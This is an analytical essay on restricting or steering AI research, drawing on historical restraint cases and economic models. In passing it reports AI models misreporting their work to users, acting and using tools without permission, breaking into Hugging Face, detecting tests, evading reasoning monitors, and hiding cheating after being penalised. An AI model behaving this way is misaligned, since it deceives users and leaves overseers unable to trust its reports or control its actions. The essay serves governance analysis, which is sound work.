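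Abandonment is probably more common in these surveys partly because fewer people stood to profit. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century, but only about $10 billion a year to a single large country that paid for it. This uncertainty about who could capture the value is, in its view, the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Makers of refrigerators, browsers and AI chips, by contrast, already had paying customers.

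The other reason is that whether a case counts as abandonment or substitution depends on whether one follows the product or the need it served. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible but not yet investigated case of restraint. People gave up CFCs but kept using refrigerators. Germany likewise gave up nuclear power but kept using electricity, some of it from coal.

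Abandonment may not last. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on geoengineering, only a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding for the field (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). The British research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling, according to its *Who decides?* (2026). Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, which would give them a benefit they could keep for themselves. Opposition also continues, and three US states ban both research and use, but only one of 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification in the latest legislative session became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*.

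Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests another explanation for successful restraint: governments can control physical assets more easily than information. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only ten have ever acquired them. Governments' ability to monitor the materials probably helped. Encryption fits this explanation well, but AI chip smuggling fits it less well. The explanation covers whether a government can stop people from getting something, but not whether they will develop a safer alternative.

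### What five cases can establish

Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The CFC case had nearly every favourable condition: wide coverage, a separable harm, a credible timetable and substitutes that buyers would accept. We therefore can't tell from it which of these were necessary. A treaty with the same coverage and timetable but an inseparable harm would be a much better test, and none of the five cases has that combination.

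The choice of cases is another problem. AI Impacts looked for possible examples for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking others and reading, then chose promising ones. This method can show that restraint happens, but not how often. Maas thinks such lists undercount restraint, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. He is probably right, but successful evasion also leaves few records, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme did for years. The five restrictions compared here are all famous, and historians are less likely to study a minor rule that firms quietly obeyed.

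Each case also had several outcomes, so the "main response" in the table is a judgment. Someone who gave more weight to Huawei's growth could call the response to the chip controls substitution, although the US government doesn't consider the substitutes safer.

There is also no neutral measure of safety that would settle such disagreements. The nuclear study cites estimates of about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.03 from nuclear power. By that measure, every German coal plant that ran in place of a reactor was far more dangerous. But many opponents of nuclear power worried about rare disasters, radioactive waste and the spread of weapons, which average death rates don't capture well.

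## Whether restrictions can steer AI research toward safety

Chemical companies could replace CFCs because buyers wanted cooling and gained nothing from the chlorine. A safer substitute for today's most capable AI would likewise have to do what people pay for, with less risk of misuse, accidents or loss of human control. The main candidates are narrow systems, systems that answer questions but don't act, and general models with safeguards shown to work.

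### Candidate substitutes

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has given biologists the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins, but it can't write an email or break into a computer. Narrow systems suit well-defined problems with plenty of data, such as weather forecasting and reading medical scans. Most people use a chatbot because they want a single assistant that can help with almost anything, and narrow systems don't meet that demand. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, changed a program that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it looked for them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

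The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a general AI system that doesn't take actions in pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues described this non-agentic "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories to explain the available data and estimates how likely each is. Another answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. The system could also check other companies' agents. Suppose an agent wants to delete some files. A theory with a probability of 90 percent implies no harm, and another with a probability of 10 percent implies a 50 percent chance of harm. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the deletion.

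Scientist AI would suit people who want explanations and forecasts, but not customers who want work done for them, unless it served as a guardrail for an agent that does the work. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

General models with safeguards would meet nearly all the legitimate demand, but the safeguards take extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. It is harder to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues certain large training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that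 the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI considers safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

Whether a safer substitute can work depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Customers don't want an agent that lies about what it did, so a developer can remove that fault without losing them. Removing an agent's skill at finding weaknesses in software could lose customers, because companies need the same skill to secure their own code that attackers need to break into it.

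### Acemoglu and Lensman on slower adoption

If nobody knows how harmful a technology is, it may be worth adopting it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. Each year without one makes people more confident that it is safe. If the disaster does come, some sectors won't be able to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. For a sector that both technologies suit equally well, society should switch when

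Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the sector's output with the new technology minus its output with the old. The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage is δ times output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

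In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability of disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology are then stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows at 2 percent a year. With these numbers, the rule gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched:

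| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly. The last term of the formula explains why. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 percent has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = 71, but if it grows at 3.8 percent, the present value is 500. The long-run benefits are also so large that society loses little by comparison if it waits a few years.

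This result holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. They note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. The 40- and 60-year waits are therefore illustrations rather than a timetable for AI.

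Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but a single rate for all sectors can't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and high-damage ones wait until a set date. Under this rule, a company might use an AI agent to sort invoices years before a power company could let one run the grid.

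### Gans on research into a harmful technology

Restrictions also affect what researchers work on. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two ways of building a technology, A and B, over two periods. Each successful step adds Δ to a technology's value. Either technology has probability μ of causing harm δ, and people learn whether it is harmful only by using it. The harm is greater than the value of one step but less than the value of two.

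Suppose A has advanced one step and turned out to be harmful, while B hasn't advanced at all. Another step would make A worth 2Δ − δ. A first step would make B worth Δ − μδ on average, because B might be harmful too. Most researchers should stay with A, the known harmful technology, when the first amount is larger, which means when

μ > (δ − Δ) ÷ δ

If Δ is 10 and δ is 12, A would be worth 8 after its second step. If B has a one-in-four chance of causing the same harm, it would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, so A is the better choice. If δ is 18, however, A would be worth only 2 and B would be worth 5.5. Untested alternatives aren't necessarily safe, and several generations of refrigerants turned out to be harmful.

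Gans then ranks four policies for a technology that has proved harmful. Making people pay for harm after it happens does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research comes last, because people keep using the harmful version they already have. A cap on training has the same weakness if it leaves existing models in use.

Liability has its own problems, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe and an unclear threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. In a related paper on the rate of AI adoption, Gans (2024) cites the economists Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

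The two models differ most on whether a more capable technology does more harm. In Gans's main version, a better technology does more good but the same amount of harm, so more research can make a harmful technology worth using. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows as fast as output. A hiring program that treats some applicants unfairly might fit Gans's assumption, but an AI system that can attack computer networks fits Acemoglu and Lensman's better, because a more capable one can do more damage. The catastrophes that motivate most proposals to limit training also fit their assumption better. Even in Gans's model, if the harm is very large (δ greater than 2Δ), a technology known to be harmful is never worth using, and the case for bans becomes stronger.

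### Banning, subsidising or testing

A government that wants a safer kind of AI could ban the risky kind, subsidise the safe kind, or permit the risky kind once it meets a safety standard. Suppose a company could earn 100 from a general agent without safeguards, 80 from one with them, and 30 from a system that only answers questions. It could also spend 10 to train the unsafe agent to pass a safety test without making it safer.

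| Product | No policy | Ban on general agents | Subsidy of 30 for the question-answering system | Permission after a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without safeguards | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Agent with safeguards | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Unsafe agent trained to pass | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Question-answering system | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The subsidy doesn't change the company's choice, because it would have to exceed 70 to make the question-answering system the best option. The ban works if the company can't move abroad, but customers lose everything else that agents do for them. Under the test, the company chooses the safeguarded agent only if cheating costs more than 20. At a cost of 10, it prefers to cheat.

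Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours a different kind of subsidy. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include secure software, early detection of epidemics and better indoor air filters. These technologies don't have to win customers away from general AI, so the gap of 70 in the table doesn't apply to them. They reduce the damage AI could do, and they would still help if someone in another country built the dangerous system. But they don't slow the dangerous technology, so the defences have to keep up with it. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin also supported liability rules and, if those weren't enough, a temporary cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's available computing power.

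In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and passing flexible laws. They argue that governments have predicted technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also point out that a capable regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

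That advice matters most for the third policy, because someone has to write the test and judge the results. NIH could count how many of its weakened bacteria survived, but AI safeguards are harder to measure. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the website ai-today.org. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed level of ability. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't specified where the first level would be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

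### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI already applies its own release standard, and in September 2026 a model failed it. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

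The decision shows that a release standard can keep a company from releasing a product it wants to sell. No law required OpenAI to cancel the product, and its rivals were free to release their own models. But OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and a developer under less pressure to do so might have set a lower standard.

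A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, which suggests progress on the second fault. The evidence on honesty is less encouraging, because in two tests it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions by adding instructions in Codex, which helps Codex users but doesn't change the model itself.

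The tests may also have become less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

Suppose half of all candidate models are well aligned, and that 90 percent of those pass a test, along with 30 percent of the badly aligned ones. A model that passes then has a 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent chance of being well aligned. If badly aligned models learn to recognise the test and 70 percent of them pass, that chance falls to 56 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent chance for an untested model.

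The standard therefore kept a worse model from the public, and the next model probably handled permission better. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that improvement carries over to ordinary use. Records of what the model does for real customers would be better evidence, as would tests that outsiders write and OpenAI never sees during training.

A release standard also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes the model involved as unreleased. OpenAI seems to agree that a release standard isn't enough, since its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate precautions for research, internal use and release, starting with sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments meant to contain a model.

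### Objections to steering AI research

One objection is that safety research and capability research overlap too much to separate. In 2022, OpenAI used human ratings to teach its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that people preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original with 175 billion. The method made the model more truthful and less toxic, but it also made it a much better product, so a government that had subsidised this research as safety work would have sped up the AI industry.

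But safety research and capabilities research overlap only partly. Monitoring an agent uses computing power without making the agent more capable, and better locks on a data centre don't improve the models inside. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) suggests checking whether scores on a safety test simply rise with general ability, and finds that on many tests they do. Honesty doesn't always rise with ability, since GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest. A funder could reasonably favour work on problems that don't disappear as models improve.

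Critics of restrictions also argue that safety researchers need the most advanced models. OpenAI could discover GPT-6.1 Astra's faults only by training it, and some kinds of deception may not appear in weaker systems. Similarly, Yamanaka found his substitute for embryonic stem cells by studying the embryonic cells themselves. This argument is strong against a complete ban on research, but weaker against limits on release, which leave the developer free to study the model, and against a temporary halt, during which researchers can still examine the best existing models. An exemption for safety research would also help, although companies would be tempted to label other work as safety research.

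Restrictions may also let less careful developers take the lead. Winter and Bullock doubt that limits in liberal democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. Stem cell research partly supports their view, since countries with flexible rules took a larger share of that field. However, AI developers aren't independent of one another. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as heavily as American officials say, slower progress in the United States would also slow them. This objection to restrictions is strongest when the less careful developer is close behind and doesn't need to copy the leader.

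### Telling defensive technologies from offensive ones

Differential technological development requires people to judge in advance which technologies reduce risk. Sandbrink and colleagues accept this and think people can sometimes do it. Using AI to find software flaws looks like an easy case, because defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before a criminal uses it.

The results so far are mixed. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-discovered flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 percent were marked as fixed, though the true share could be higher because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list.

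Between January and mid-November 2026, people recorded more than 100,000 flaws across all software, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to around 1,400.

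Whether this technology is defensive depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose AI reports 100 flaws a month in a free program whose volunteers can fix 20. The list of known, unfixed flaws grows by 80 a month, and anyone who gets the list can use it to attack the program. Finding flaws faster would make matters worse unless the volunteers could also fix enough of them to keep up. Large companies with paid engineers are better able to keep up. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone.

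The critics are therefore right that a technology can't be labelled defensive just because of what it does. But anyone could have foreseen that volunteers would struggle with thousands of reports, and a programme of defensive acceleration could have paid for repairs as well as discovery. Effects are harder to predict when nobody has used the technology yet, as is the case with most proposals for AI.

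### Buying time or moving the risk

The best argument for restriction is that safety work takes time and competition leaves too little of it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was securing its research computers, monitoring more of its models' reasoning and doing more alignment research. It did this after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Anthropic announced a similar delay in November.

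Both companies acted voluntarily, but a law may still be needed. OpenAI itself argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. A rule covering all developers would remove that disadvantage, as the Montreal Protocol did for chemical companies. If a mistake could be irreversible, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even a delay with serious drawbacks may be worthwhile.

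A delay achieves little unless it produces safeguards or knowledge that wouldn't otherwise exist by the time development resumes. In their example, one year without a disaster only lowers the estimated probability that one is coming from 20 to 19.2 percent.

The best argument against restriction is that it would move or hide the risk without removing it. Work can move to another country, or from a company's public products to models that only its staff use. Pressure to pass tests can also teach a model to conceal what it is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing out plans to cheat on programming tasks. It often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor that read this reasoning then reported less misbehaviour than there was, so a regulator who relied on such a monitor would think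 the rule was working.

The disagreement depends on how much safer a restriction makes careful developers and how much it helps careless ones catch up. As a rough example, suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches a dangerous capability first, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that the careless developer has a 10 percent chance of being first. The total risk is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 percent. Now suppose a restriction gives the careful developer time to reduce its own risk to 2 percent but lets the careless one catch up. The total stays below 6.5 percent as long as the careless developer's chance of being first is under 25 percent.

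If the careful developer uses the time only to improve its test scores, its real risk stays at 5 percent, and any increase in the careless developer's chance of being first makes the world less safe. If that chance is 15 percent, for example, the total risk rises to 7.25 percent. People who favour restriction generally expect the extra time to produce real safeguards and rivals to catch up slowly, while opponents expect the reverse. Nobody has measured, for AI, whether the extra time produces real safeguards or how quickly rivals catch up.
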